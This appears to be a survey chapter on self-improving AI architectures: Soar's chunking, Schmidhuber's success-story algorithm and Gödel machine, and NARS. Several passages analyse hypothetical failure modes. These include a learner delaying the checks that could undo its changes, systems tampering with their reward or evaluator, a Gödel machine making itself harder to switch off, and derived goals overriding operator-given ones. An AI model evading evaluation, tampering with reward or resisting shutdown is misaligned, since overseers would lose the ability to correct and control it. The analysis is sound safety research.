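GenProg tries many changes to a program and keeps one that passes its tests. Soar, a rule-based architecture from the early 1980s, derives each new rule from a record of its own reasoning and can start using the rule at once, without testing it. A rule can therefore take effect even if its derivation left something out.

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar as a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of general mechanisms for storing and applying knowledge. Designers build an agent by writing rules for these mechanisms to run. Soar agents have controlled robots and played computer games.

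### From impasse to rule

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes how an agent chooses its next step. Soar fires every rule whose conditions match working memory, which contains the agent's current situation and goals. Some rules propose operators, which are actions such as moving forward or adding two numbers. Other rules add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that the agent should reject a particular operator. A fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select an operator, further rules carry it out, and the cycle repeats.

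Soar reaches an impasse when no rule proposes an operator, the preferences do not settle the choice, or no rule can carry out the selected operator. It creates a substate, a temporary workspace in which the agent can use all its knowledge to resolve the impasse. Whatever the substate adds to the original state is a result. Soar then builds a rule, called a chunk, that will produce the same result in one step next time.

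Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current manual, includes the full record of a chunk from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. The agent has selected an operator to pick up block B3 but has no rule that carries it out directly. In the substate, five rules fire:

1. Three rules give the substate a link to the original state, the name of the operator and the block to pick up.
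2. A fourth rule proposes moving the gripper above the block. It fires because the block is clear and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else.
3. A fifth rule sends the gripper the command to move. This command is the result.

Soar now works backward from the command. The fifth rule tested the proposed move, which existed only in the substate, so Soar goes back to the rule that proposed it. That rule tested the positions of the block and the gripper, which were in working memory before the impasse, and Soar keeps those tests as conditions. The operator's name and the block lead back to the original pick-up operator, which also becomes a condition. Apart from some bookkeeping, the chunk amounts to this:

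*If the operator is to pick up a block, the block is clear, and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, then command the gripper to move above the block.*

Soar leaves out the proposed move and the substate's copies. It replaces B3 with a variable because the original rules would have treated any block the same way. It keeps the values "up" and "nothing" because the rules tested for those specific values.

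*Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) reports that a Soar system for configuring computers needed 20 to 200 times fewer steps when it repeated a task it had already learned.

### When a rule costs more than it saves

Soar must match a rule's conditions against working memory before the rule can save any steps. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Explanation-Based Learning*, Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1986) warned that learning methods of this kind can produce complex expressions that take a lot of computation to use. Their system, PRODIGY, tried to simplify its rules after learning them. Minton later used the term "utility problem" for the general difficulty that a system can learn useful rules and still become slower overall.

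Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom measured the problem in Soar in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990). They measured the gain from taking fewer actions separately from the change in speed per action. Multiplying the two gives the overall change in matching speed, and a figure below 1 means that learning slowed the system down.

| Task | Chunks learned | Gain from fewer actions | Speed per action | Overall speed |
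|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.59 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.54 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.53 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.09 | 0.45 | 5.04 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.20 | 0.83 | 5.16 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.13 | 0.57 | 5.22 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.59 | 0.89 | 10.27 |

In the magic-square task, five new rules made each action about 25 times slower, and total matching time quadrupled. Tambe and colleagues found only these four expensive tasks among several dozen in Soar's history. But a designer could not have predicted the slowdown by counting the new rules, because a handful was enough to cause it.

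The grid task shows why matching a chunk can take so much computation. The agent must travel between two points that are four steps apart, and each point connects to four neighbors. While solving the problem, the agent considers four moves at each step and uses heuristics or outside guidance to choose one. The chunk's conditions test whether any path of length four connects the two points. Soar's matcher cannot use heuristics and always finds every possible match, so it generates 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches in a single step.

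Tambe and colleagues' remedy was to restrict what rules could express. In the original version, a point had one attribute, "connected", with four values. In the restricted version, every attribute has exactly one value, so a point has separate attributes for its neighbors above, below, left and right. A chunk for the path up, right, up, right then needs only four partial matches, but it applies to no other path. For a path of length *p*, the costs compare as follows:

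- One general chunk needs (4^(*p*+1) − 4)/3 partial matches.
- The restricted version needs (*p* + 1)² chunks to cover the same pairs of points, with *p* partial matches each.

With *p* = 4, that is 340 partial matches against 100. With *p* = 8, it is 87,380 against 648.

The restriction worked on the tasks the researchers tried. After learning, the magic-square task took 2.72 seconds instead of 18.72. The eight-puzzle took 8.88 seconds instead of 34.56, although the agent needed 86 chunks where 11 had been enough. The researchers added hand-picked training problems until the narrower rules covered the same situations. The experiment therefore shows that many narrow rules can be fast to use, but not that an agent would learn the right ones by itself.

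Tambe and colleagues called their goal "safety of chunking", meaning only that learning should not slow Soar down. They rejected several other controls. A time limit on matching might, at a critical moment, stop a rule that was operating an external device. A person could watch for slow rules and remove them, but Soar was supposed to run without depending on its user. Discarding slow rules automatically, much as AERA would later remove models it did not use, would have required a new fixed mechanism that could not handle every situation. These objections were reasonable for a project that aimed at autonomy, but an operator who mainly wanted control might have accepted the time limit and the human monitoring.

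*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* describes a less restrictive approach. Ordinary chunking loses some of the information that guided the original search, including the preferences that led the agent to choose one path over another. If the new rule keeps that information, matching it takes no more computation than solving the original problem did. This guarantee is weaker than that of restricted attributes, which limit the computation needed to match any rule, including rules written by people.

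### A hundred thousand cheap rules

Even rules that each take little time to match can slow a system down if there are enough of them. Bloat in genetic programming has a similar effect, but a large rule base may consist entirely of useful rules. *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* describes a system that learned 113,938 rules, the most of any AI system at the time. The paper reports that the two standard matching algorithms, Rete and Treat, did not scale well to that many rules.

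Rete stores partial matches in a network so that it does not have to start again whenever working memory changes. At each junction, it combines matches for a rule's earlier conditions with items that satisfy the next one. If one side is empty, there is nothing to combine, but standard Rete still does some work there whenever the other side changes. With 100,000 rules, most of this work is useless. Robert Doorenbos's version, Rete/UL, disconnects a junction from one side while the other is empty and reconnects it when needed. The agent's behavior stays the same because the disconnected junctions could not have produced a match.

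*Combining Left and Right Unlinking* (Doorenbos, 1994) reported that five of seven test systems could each learn more than 100,000 rules without significantly increasing the work needed for matching. *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) found that the new algorithm greatly reduced or eliminated the utility problem in all the test systems. Several people had written these systems for different purposes, which makes the result more convincing. But the algorithm does not solve the problem in the grid task, where a single rule can still require an exponential amount of work.

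### Rules that leave out a condition

In 1986, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell analyzed why some chunks were overgeneral: they fired in situations where the original reasoning would have reached a different result. Steier and colleagues summarize the analysis with the example of finding the highest number in a set. The agent compares each number with the highest so far and stops when none are left.

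Suppose the set is 3, 5 and 8. The agent finds that 5 is higher than 3 and that 8 is higher than 5, then runs out of numbers and returns 8. Soar traces the answer back to the two comparisons and builds a rule: *if a set contains three numbers, the second higher than the first and the third higher than the second, then the third is the highest*. The answer also depended on there being no fourth number, but the rule has no condition for that. Given 3, 5, 8 and 12, the rule would return both 8 and 12 as the highest.

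The agent detected that it had finished when no more rules could fire, which Soar treats as another impasse. A correct chunk would have to include a condition capturing why none of them could fire. Steier and colleagues considered this logically possible but computationally intractable, and the resulting rule might be slower than the original reasoning. Soar therefore left the condition out.

Chunking only adds rules, so it cannot change or delete a bad one. *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar* (Laird, 1988) proposed correcting the agent's decisions instead of its stored rules. For example, a new rule might reject an operator that an old rule wrongly favors. This approach needed no change to the architecture, but unlike a rollback, it leaves the bad rule in memory, so the correction must apply in every situation where that rule would do harm.

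### The redesign and the manual's warnings

A later redesign, called explanation-based behavior summarization, made chunks more general and removed some sources of error. The old version recorded only the particular values that rules had matched, while the new one also records which values were variables and what limits the rules placed on them. An agent that learned 1,263 rules for arithmetic under Soar 9.4 learned only 8 under Soar 9.6. Since each rule now covers many more cases, a missing condition can also cause more errors.

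Laird writes that the new design ensures that chunks are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. The Soar manual counts a chunk as correct if, without it, the agent would go through the original reasoning and get exactly the same results. The manual lists several known ways chunks can still fail this test, so Laird's statement is too strong as a description of the released software.

| What the reasoning depended on | How the chunk can go wrong | What Soar does or the designer can do |
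|---|---|---|
| Something being absent from the substate | The chunk does not test for its absence | Move the information to the original state, or turn on a filter that rejects such chunks |
| Running out of things to do | The chunk has no condition for this, as with the highest number | Add a special test that tells Soar not to build a chunk |
| Preferences that ruled out other operators | The reasons for the preferences are missing | Turn on an option that includes them |
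| A random or numerically weighted choice | The agent might choose differently next time | Soar detects this and discards the chunk |
| Facts recalled from long-term memory | The facts may change, or the chunk may not test them | Recall them in a higher-level state, or test for matching facts there |

The manual calls the special test for running out of things to do "a bit of a hack". The filter in the first row is the only optional correctness filter in version 9.6.0. It is off by default because ignoring an absence is often harmless, and in some agents turning it on would stop all learning. Chunking is also off by default. Designers can turn it on everywhere or only in chosen substates, and can make Soar pause after each new chunk or whenever it detects a problem.

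A chunk that passes the manual's test can still be harmful. If the agent reasoned from a false belief, the chunk will reproduce the mistake faster and without the intermediate steps.

### What stays fixed

An agent's rules cannot change the decision procedure, the matcher, the chunking mechanism or the list of possible impasses. They also cannot inspect or edit other rules, because Soar stores rules as compiled code that the agent cannot access. Eurisko's heuristics could rewrite one another and the records their scores depended on, whereas a bad rule in Soar can affect other rules only through working memory or through chunks built from reasoning that used it.

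Because of these limits, a designer can trace many errors to a single rule. If the gripper moved when it should not have, the designer could look up which rule sent the command. If that rule was a chunk, a tool called the explainer could show the five original rule firings, the conditions each one tested and where those conditions came from. The designer could then see whether the original reasoning was wrong or chunking had lost a condition. The explainer has to be recording when Soar builds the chunk, but it is efficient enough that Soar's developers often record every chunk.

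According to the manual, the redesign's more complex analysis makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", which is why the developers built the explainer. Soar can also build chunks from other chunks, so a designer may have to trace a mistake back through several generations of rules.

Soar now also has reinforcement learning, which adjusts numerical preferences in existing rules according to reward. A bad choice may then result from many small adjustments rather than one faulty rule. Ordinary rules create the reward, so it is less well protected than the decision procedure. An overgeneral chunk could presumably create reward that the agent had not earned, although Laird describes no such case. Soar uses the numerical preferences only when its other preferences leave the choice open, so a designer's rule against collisions can still exclude a dangerous action,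 however much reward the agent has learned to expect from it.

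## The success-story algorithm and the Gödel machine: undo or prove

Soar's chunking can add a bad rule but cannot remove one. Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues at IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Switzerland, worked on how a system should decide which of its own changes to keep. Their success-story algorithm tries a change, measures the reward that follows, and undoes the change if reward does not arrive faster than before. Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine, makes a change only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

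### Undoing changes that do not speed up reward

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner whose behavior depends on a policy, a set of adjustable values such as the probability of each action. Some actions change the policy. Before such an action runs, the learner copies the old values onto a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at the top. From time to time, the success-story algorithm checks the recent changes, then adds a tag to the stack to record the time and the total reward so far. It keeps or undoes all changes made between two checks as a group.

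A check starts with the newest tag. The algorithm compares the reward per step since that tag with the reward per step since the tag below it. If the newer figure is higher, the check ends and the changes stay. If not, the algorithm restores the old values, removes the tag and repeats the comparison one level down. The lowest tag has to beat the average over the learner's whole life. After the check, the surviving tags satisfy

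*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁))/(*t* − *t*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂))/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

where *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to the present time *t*, and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times of the surviving tags, oldest first.

For example, suppose the total reward at time 100 is 60, so the lifetime average is 0.6 per step. The learner made one change at time 40, when its total was 10, and another at time 80, when its total was 50.

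| Change made at | Reward since | Steps since | Reward per step | Must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.83 | Undone |
| 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.6 | Kept |

The later change would have failed even at 0.7 per step, which is above the lifetime average. The criterion simplifies to requiring that each surviving change begin a period in which reward comes in faster than in the period before. Here the learner earned 0.25 per step up to time 40, 1 per step from 40 to 80, and 0.5 per step after that.

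The clock never restarts, and it runs even while the learner computes or tests a change. A change that takes a long time to compute must therefore bring enough extra reward to make up for that time.

### A maze with harder and harder goals

One experiment used a 23-by-23-square maze with seven goals, each farther from the start than the one before. The learner wrote short programs from nine instructions, such as one that moves forward until a wall blocks the way, then turns left. It chose programs by Levin search, which gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability. Whenever a program reached a goal, a fixed procedure raised the probabilities of the instructions in it. The learner had to find goals 1 to 4 in each of ten rounds, then goals 1 to 5 in ten more, and so on up to goal 7.

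Without the success-story algorithm, every learned change stayed in place, and the 40 rounds took 1.82 million steps. With it, they took 873,000, and the learner finished with 63 changes in place instead of 996. These figures come from each version's best learning rate. The algorithm made a bigger difference at other rates. The learner solved every task at all 95 rates tested when it used the algorithm, but only at small rates when it didn't.

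Goal 6 shows where the savings came from. The shortest program for goal 5 ended with an instruction to walk to the next wall and turn right. Goal 6 needed a jump back to an earlier instruction at that point, but learning goal 5 had made jumps unlikely. As time passed without reward, the algorithm undid recent changes until jumps became likely again. The first round that included goal 6 took 85,000 steps instead of 192,000.

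In the maze, the procedure that changed the probabilities was fixed, but another experiment put it under the learner's control. One of the learner's seven instructions raised the probability of a chosen instruction, which could be itself. The learner had to compute five formulas of increasing difficulty, from *x* + *y* to (*x* + *y* − *z*)⁸. After about 100 million trials it could compute the last one almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. Of roughly 500,000 changes the learner made to its policy, about 200 remained at the end. The gradual increase in difficulty also helped, and Schmidhuber and colleagues report no run without the undo rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

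### What a reward rate leaves out

The algorithm observes each change only once, through the reward that follows it. If the tasks in the worked example happened to become harder at time 80, the learner lost a good change through bad luck. A useless change made just before a run of easy tasks would have survived. A change also gets credit for reward that later changes produced. Schmidhuber and colleagues intended this, because an early change may make later ones possible. But it also lets a useless change survive alongside a useful one, much as useless code survives in a good program in genetic programming.

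The algorithm can take a long time to undo a change whose harm appears late. Suppose the learner earned 0.25 points per step before the change at time 40 and 1 point per step after it, until a side effect of the change stops all reward at time 1,040. The algorithm keeps the change until the average reward since the change falls to 0.25, which takes another 3,000 steps. It also has to remove any later changes on the stack first, even if they did no harm. Interlisp's UNDO command could reverse an old change and leave the newer ones in place.

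As with the mail program's misfiled messages, restoring the old policy does not reverse what the learner has already done. The algorithm must run a change before evaluating it, so it suits tasks where a bad trial only wastes time. In the maze, the learner returned to the start after hitting a wall.

If the reward were corrupted, the algorithm would work against its designers' goals. Suppose the faulty rule in the mail program could inflate the reward as well as its own score. Reward would appear to come in faster, so the algorithm would keep the rule. It would also undo any later change that restored correct filing, because that change would slow the reward down again. The experiments avoided this problem because the learner had no instruction that could write to the reward.

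The learner had some influence over when the checks took place. In the version that controlled its own changes, one instruction ended a series of changes and could set how many nonzero rewards had to arrive before the next check. Schmidhuber and colleagues wanted the learner to discover how long to wait for delayed rewards, and they acknowledge that it could temporarily protect itself from evaluation this way. A change that stopped all reward would also have postponed the check that could undo it. They kept every probability from falling below 0.001, so the learner would probably have found a reward again eventually. For the formula experiment they fixed the wait at five rewards, though a timer outside the learner's control would have been safer still.

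### The Gödel machine: proof before change

A system that proves a change worthwhile before making it avoids the consequences of a bad one. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a machine that runs two programs side by side. A solver works on the machine's tasks, and a proof searcher looks for useful rewrites of the machine's software. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

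The software includes a set of axioms, statements that the machine accepts without proof. They describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs of computing, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also define a utility function, which assigns a value to the machine's prospects. A typical one is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time *T*:

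*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)].

A rewrite happens in three steps:

1. The proof searcher generates programs that write proofs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability, as in the maze experiment. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference or an observation of the machine's own state, so no invalid step can get in.
2. One of these programs also proposes a rewrite, a piece of code that can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.
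3. If the proof ends with the statement that running the rewrite at a certain time has a higher utility than not running it, the machine runs the rewrite at that time.

Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns 1 point per task, and each task takes 100 steps. A proposed rewrite takes 10,000 steps to install and cuts each task to 80 steps. The machine would then complete 990,000 ÷ 80 = 12,375 tasks instead of 10,000. To justify the rewrite, the machine must also prove that making it now is better than waiting, because if it leaves its software alone, its searcher keeps running and might find something better. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in the sense that making it now is worth more than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

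No part of the software is fixed. The machine could even replace its utility function, but only with one that is better by the old one's standard. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that the machine might adopt a "bogus" function that promises huge rewards. This restriction protects the utility function but not the reward signals it adds up. If the axioms count a certain input as reward, and the machine can find a way to produce that input itself, then tampering is provably useful, for the reason Africa and Ting give. Schmidhuber mentions a mild version of this, in which a task consists of endlessly repeating one rewarding action. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the searcher.

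This design gives an operator no special standing. Schmidhuber notes that the utility function accounts for ways of extending the machine's life. He gives the example of a robot that searches for gasoline and lives longer as a by-product of seeking reward. By the same logic, a rewrite that made the robot harder to switch off could qualify as an improvement unless the utility function penalized it. The design has no rollback for completed rewrites, because it assumes a proved rewrite will never need undoing.

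### Finding the proofs and trusting the axioms

The proof search could take impossibly long. Suppose each instruction in a proof-writing program is one of ten equally likely options, and the shortest program that finds a useful proof has 30 instructions. That program has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the searcher needs about 10³⁰ steps before it runs the program's first instruction. At a billion steps per second, that is about 30 trillion years. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but in this example the constant is 10³⁰.

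Schmidhuber replies that the machine may find easy proofs early on and use them to speed up its searcher, and that designers can supply useful theorems as extra axioms. He also argues that a proof doesn't have to calculate exact utilities, since it may be enough to show that a subroutine will run twice as fast and that this will save more time than installing it takes. These replies are reasonable, but they move much of the work to the designers. Michael Zhang, a doctoral student in Toronto, objects that the proof searcher is the hard part of the design, and that if a Gödel machine could produce general intelligence, building one must be as difficult as producing general intelligence.

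Some useful rewrites have no proof. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that, for a related class of self-improving programs, no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. The Gödel machine ignores any rewrite that it cannot prove useful. This is a good default for safety, although a machine that never found a proof would keep its original software.

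A faster theorem prover would speed up the search for proofs but would not correct false axioms. If the axioms wrongly imply that a certain kind of ground can bear a rover's weight, the machine might validly prove that a shorter route is better and then sink into the sand. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can express uncertainty by describing the environment as one of many possible probability distributions and by treating the hardware as unreliable. The guarantee then covers only the environments that the designers included. A harmful change can therefore satisfy an incomplete set of axioms, just as it can pass a weak test.

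A false axiom can do worse damage when an observation contradicts it. Suppose one axiom is that a sensor never reads 0, and one day it does. The machine can record the reading as a theorem that contradicts the axiom. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that erasing the solver is useful. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms for this reason. He notes that a prediction with a probability below 1 need not cause a contradiction when it turns out wrong, so a careful designer would avoid certainties wherever possible.

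### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

Another objection applies even if the axioms are true and the search is fast. Suppose the machine is evaluating a new version of itself that has the same axioms and a slightly better proof searcher. The natural argument that the new version will behave well has three steps: it will make only changes it has proved useful, whatever it proves is true, and so its changes will be useful. The second step requires the machine to trust every proof from its own axioms.

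Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out that kind of blanket trust. It applies to formal systems that can express basic arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. For any statement S, if such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every S would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so no consistent system can do it. The machine thus cannot approve the new version on the general ground that its future proofs will be correct.

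The machine could trust a successor with weaker axioms. But that successor could trust only one with even weaker axioms, and the machine would lose some reasoning power with each such rewrite.

None of this contradicts Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. But such proofs may be rare for the rewrites that matter most, those that change how the machine reasons. Schmidhuber argues that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". That argument is weaker for these rewrites than for the limits of proof in general, because an outside reviewer who accepts stronger axioms may be able to prove the successor sound even though the machine cannot.

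Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that, like the Gödel machine, approve a change to themselves only if they can prove it safe. They expect such an agent to leave most of its architecture intact most of the time, and they show that, despite the obstacle, it can justify minor modifications under certain assumptions about the outside world.

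### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to turn the design into working software. He and Schmidhuber presented plans in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and in a 2012 book chapter, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*. The work was still under way in October 2013, when Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him for *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

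By then Steunebrink had built Sleight, a platform that translates programs from Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and runs them on a virtual machine whose state the programs can inspect and change. Like Wand and Friedman's Brown, Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of saved states instead of a tower of interpreters. It divides computation into very small blocks, which gives a program about 50 million chances per second to stop and examine itself. A program can easily cripple itself, but according to Steunebrink it cannot crash the virtual machine. Sleight therefore has the fixed core that Schmidhuber's design lacks in software, and an experimenter could restart a program that had damaged itself.

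Steunebrink considered the mechanics of self-inspection solved, but not the reasoning. The machine still needed a formal description of how its own code runs, and its theorem prover had to prove things about a running program that contained the prover. Most automated reasoning assumes that its subject doesn't change during the proof. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle and warned that when an agent modifies its own software, "there may be no way back".

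*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes the Gödel machine as setting the field's "theoretical ceiling". According to Zhang and colleagues, practical systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests, and even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language-model agent that rewrites its own code, depends on outside benchmarks.

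Steunebrink and Schmidhuber did not rely on proof alone either. Both contributed to AERA, which improves itself by learning from experience (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2013). Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was "hedging my bets". He doubted that anyone could start a Gödel machine and just wait for results. He expected that people would have to spend a lot of time with a growing system, testing it now and then, as schools test children, and correcting it where necessary.

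## NARS: learned goals and skills under fixed inference rules

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has worked since the early 1990s on the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which, unlike the Gödel machine, has no axioms about the world. NARS can revise any of its beliefs and can come to pursue goals that nobody gave it, but its rules of inference stay fixed.

Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with too little knowledge and too few resources. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) derives three requirements from this premise. The system must work with constant processing power and memory, handle problems that arrive at any moment and whose solutions may lose value with delay, and accept any content its language can express. Such a system can never consider everything it knows and cannot assume the future will resemble the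 past.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues dismiss Schmidhuber's approach to self-improvement as unrealistic. They object that it assumes a system can be sure a change will help and has enough computing resources to find out. The proofs in his Gödel machine do account for the computing resources used, but the objection has some merit because the search for a proof can take a long time.

### Truth as a record of evidence

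NARS stores its knowledge in a formal language called Narsese. The statement "robin → bird", for example, means that a robin is a kind of bird. Each belief has a truth value made up of two numbers, which summarize the evidence so far. If *w*⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and *w* is the total amount, then

frequency *f* = *w*⁺/*w* and confidence *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*).

Confidence is the amount of present evidence divided by the total there would be after *k* more units arrived. The constant *k* is at least 1, and usually 1, and it determines how quickly confidence grows.

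Suppose a robot has pushed a door four times, and the door opened three times. Its belief that pushing opens the door has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. A second robot then reports six other pushes, three of which opened the door. The two sets of evidence don't overlap, so the revision rule adds them up. The door has now opened on 6 of 10 pushes, which gives a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. The frequency has fallen, but the confidence has risen because there is more evidence. If the two sets had overlapped, adding them would have counted some pushes twice, so NARS would have chosen one of the two judgments instead.

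For decisions, NARS combines frequency (*f*) and confidence (*c*) into an expectation, *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5. In the example, the expectation falls from 0.70 to 0.59. With no evidence, it would be 0.5. Confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, so new evidence can always change a belief.

### How NARS programs itself

NARS starts with built-in operations, such as moving a robot forward, and learns what they do. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how this works in OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version that he developed:

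1. ONA keeps a short list of the most recent events. If a ball is to the left of a bat, the bat moves left, and the ball is then in line with it, ONA forms a rule that links the situation, the operation and the outcome.
2. Each repetition adds positive evidence, but less of it if more time passed between the events. This is ONA's answer to the credit-assignment problem.
3. When the situation recurs, ONA immediately adds a little negative evidence. If the predicted outcome follows, the positive evidence outweighs it.
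4. Given a goal, ONA looks for rules that lead to it. If the best available operation has a high enough expectation, ONA executes it. Otherwise the starting situations of those rules become new goals, and the search continues from them.

ONA can therefore link rules into a plan that it has never carried out. NARS can also store a sequence of operations as a compound operation and run it later without planning it again. Wang and colleagues call this self-programming. *Goal and Operation*, a set of lecture notes on NARS, describes Narsese as a programming language and the inference engine as its interpreter. On Thórisson and colleagues' scale, this kind of self-programming is level one, since the system composes programs from actions it already has. In *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (2020), Wang, Hammer and colleagues plan to let the system connect new outside operations while it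 runs, but the version they describe allowed only built-in ones.

NARS derives goals in much the same way as beliefs. In one of the 2018 demonstrations, it learns that Michael sold a car and then became rich. From this single case it forms the belief that selling a car makes the seller rich, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.31. It then receives the goal of becoming rich, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, and derives the goal of selling a car. The new goal's confidence is the product of these four numbers, about 0.28. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating a sequence of events as evidence of cause often leads to mistakes. They expect NARS to correct this mistake when it learns of people who sold cars and did not get rich, but the goal can influence what the system does until then.

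NARS can also act on its own reasoning through what Wang calls mental operations. One directs attention to a concept, another turns a sentence into a new goal, and another reports how satisfied the system is overall. A proposed operation called `doubt` would lower the confidence of a belief without any new evidence. NARS has to learn when to use these operations, just as it learns to use a robot's arm. Wang and colleagues note in their 2020 design report that it may have to try some of them first, and that such experiments "bring risks and dangers".

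One such risk is that NARS could tamper with its own evaluator. NARS measures satisfaction by how closely its beliefs about the world match its desires, and it uses overall satisfaction to raise or lower the priority of beliefs, goals and concepts. One mental operation, `believe`, enters a sentence into memory as a judgment. In principle, a NARS that wanted a door open could raise its satisfaction by entering the judgment that the door was open. The designers foresaw part of this problem. A proposed operation called `assume` would create beliefs without evidence, and the report rules out using such beliefs to settle a goal. The report sets no such condition for `believe`. It describes no case of tampering, but Eurisko's H59 was able to inflate its own score because it had access to a record that the score depended on.

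### What NARS can and cannot change

Like Soar, NARS has a fixed core, written in an ordinary programming language.

| Part | Can NARS change it while running? |
|---|---|
| Grammar of Narsese, inference rules, set of mental operations | No |
| Basic routines for control and memory | No, though mental operations can influence what they select |
| Control parameters | Some of them, in the 2020 design |
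| Beliefs, concepts and learned skills | Yes |
| Derived goals | Yes |
| Goals supplied by people | It can lower their priority or ignore them |

The last row matters most for safety. Wang fixed how NARS learns but not its motivation, whereas AERA's designers, who used a related logic, prevented the system from changing its own drives. A protected inference rule ensures that NARS weighs evidence as its designers intended, but it does not limit the content of the resulting goals.

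The fixed core limits how much computation a bad rule can use. Each inference step takes roughly constant time, on the order of a millisecond, and each store of beliefs, goals or concepts has a fixed capacity. When a store is full, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority. Too much learning therefore makes NARS forget, rather than slowing every later action as a learned rule in Soar could.

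The core does less to keep the system readable. When NARS uses a long compound term often, an operation called `compile` gives it a short name. The name and the compound start with the same meaning, but each can acquire new associations from experience, and NARS may eventually forget one of them. If it forgets the compound, a designer might have no definition to check the short name against.

### Goals that outlive their purpose

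NARS derives a new goal from a parent goal and a belief, but then processes the new goal independently. This can lead to what Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, describes as "goal alienation", in which a goal that began as a means becomes an end in itself. Pursuing it may even obstruct the original goal.

For example, suppose an office manager tells a robot to keep the plants healthy. The robot learns that watering them helps and that it needs a full tank to water them, so it derives the goal of keeping the tank full. The manager later installs automatic irrigation that uses the same water supply. The plants no longer need the robot to water them, but it may still pursue the goal of keeping its tank full. This could leave too little water for the irrigation system, and the plants would dry out.

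Wang gives several reasons for not tying a derived goal to its parent. Tracking every derivation would take too much memory and time. A derived goal may also serve other goals, or its parent may become active again. The belief that linked the two goals was only a summary of past experience, so the system can't determine with certainty whether the derived goal still has value.

NARS filters derived goals before acting on them. It first uses each one to adjust the desire value of the event in question. This value combines evidence from all the goals considered so far, and only events with a high desire value become goals that the system pursues. If two goals require opposite actions, the system pursues the one with the higher desire value. The robot might therefore stop filling its tank if it learned that this harms the plants, and if the goal of keeping them healthy still had enough weight.

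The parent goal may not keep that weight. In the 2020 design, each time NARS processes a task, it multiplies the task's priority by 1 − *h*, where *h* measures how far the system has achieved it. A goal with a priority of 0.9 that is 80% achieved drops to 0.18. This makes sense for a goal that can be completed, but a safety rule such as "keep the fire exit clear" is fully achieved for as long as nothing goes wrong, so it could be among the first to lose priority. The concept may still store the desire, and a related event could reactivate it. An operator could also raise the rule's priority by re-entering it regularly. These effects follow from the published formulas, but nobody appears to have measured their strength in practice.

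Wang considers goal alienation unavoidable: "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together." He points out that people enjoy art and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served. He argues that a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be as unintelligent as a conventional computer. But designers can limit how far derived goals drift from the original ones without requiring such proof. In Soar, for instance, a substate exists only to resolve a particular impasse. A system might also remember the parent goals of only its most consequential goals and check from time to time whether those parents still apply.

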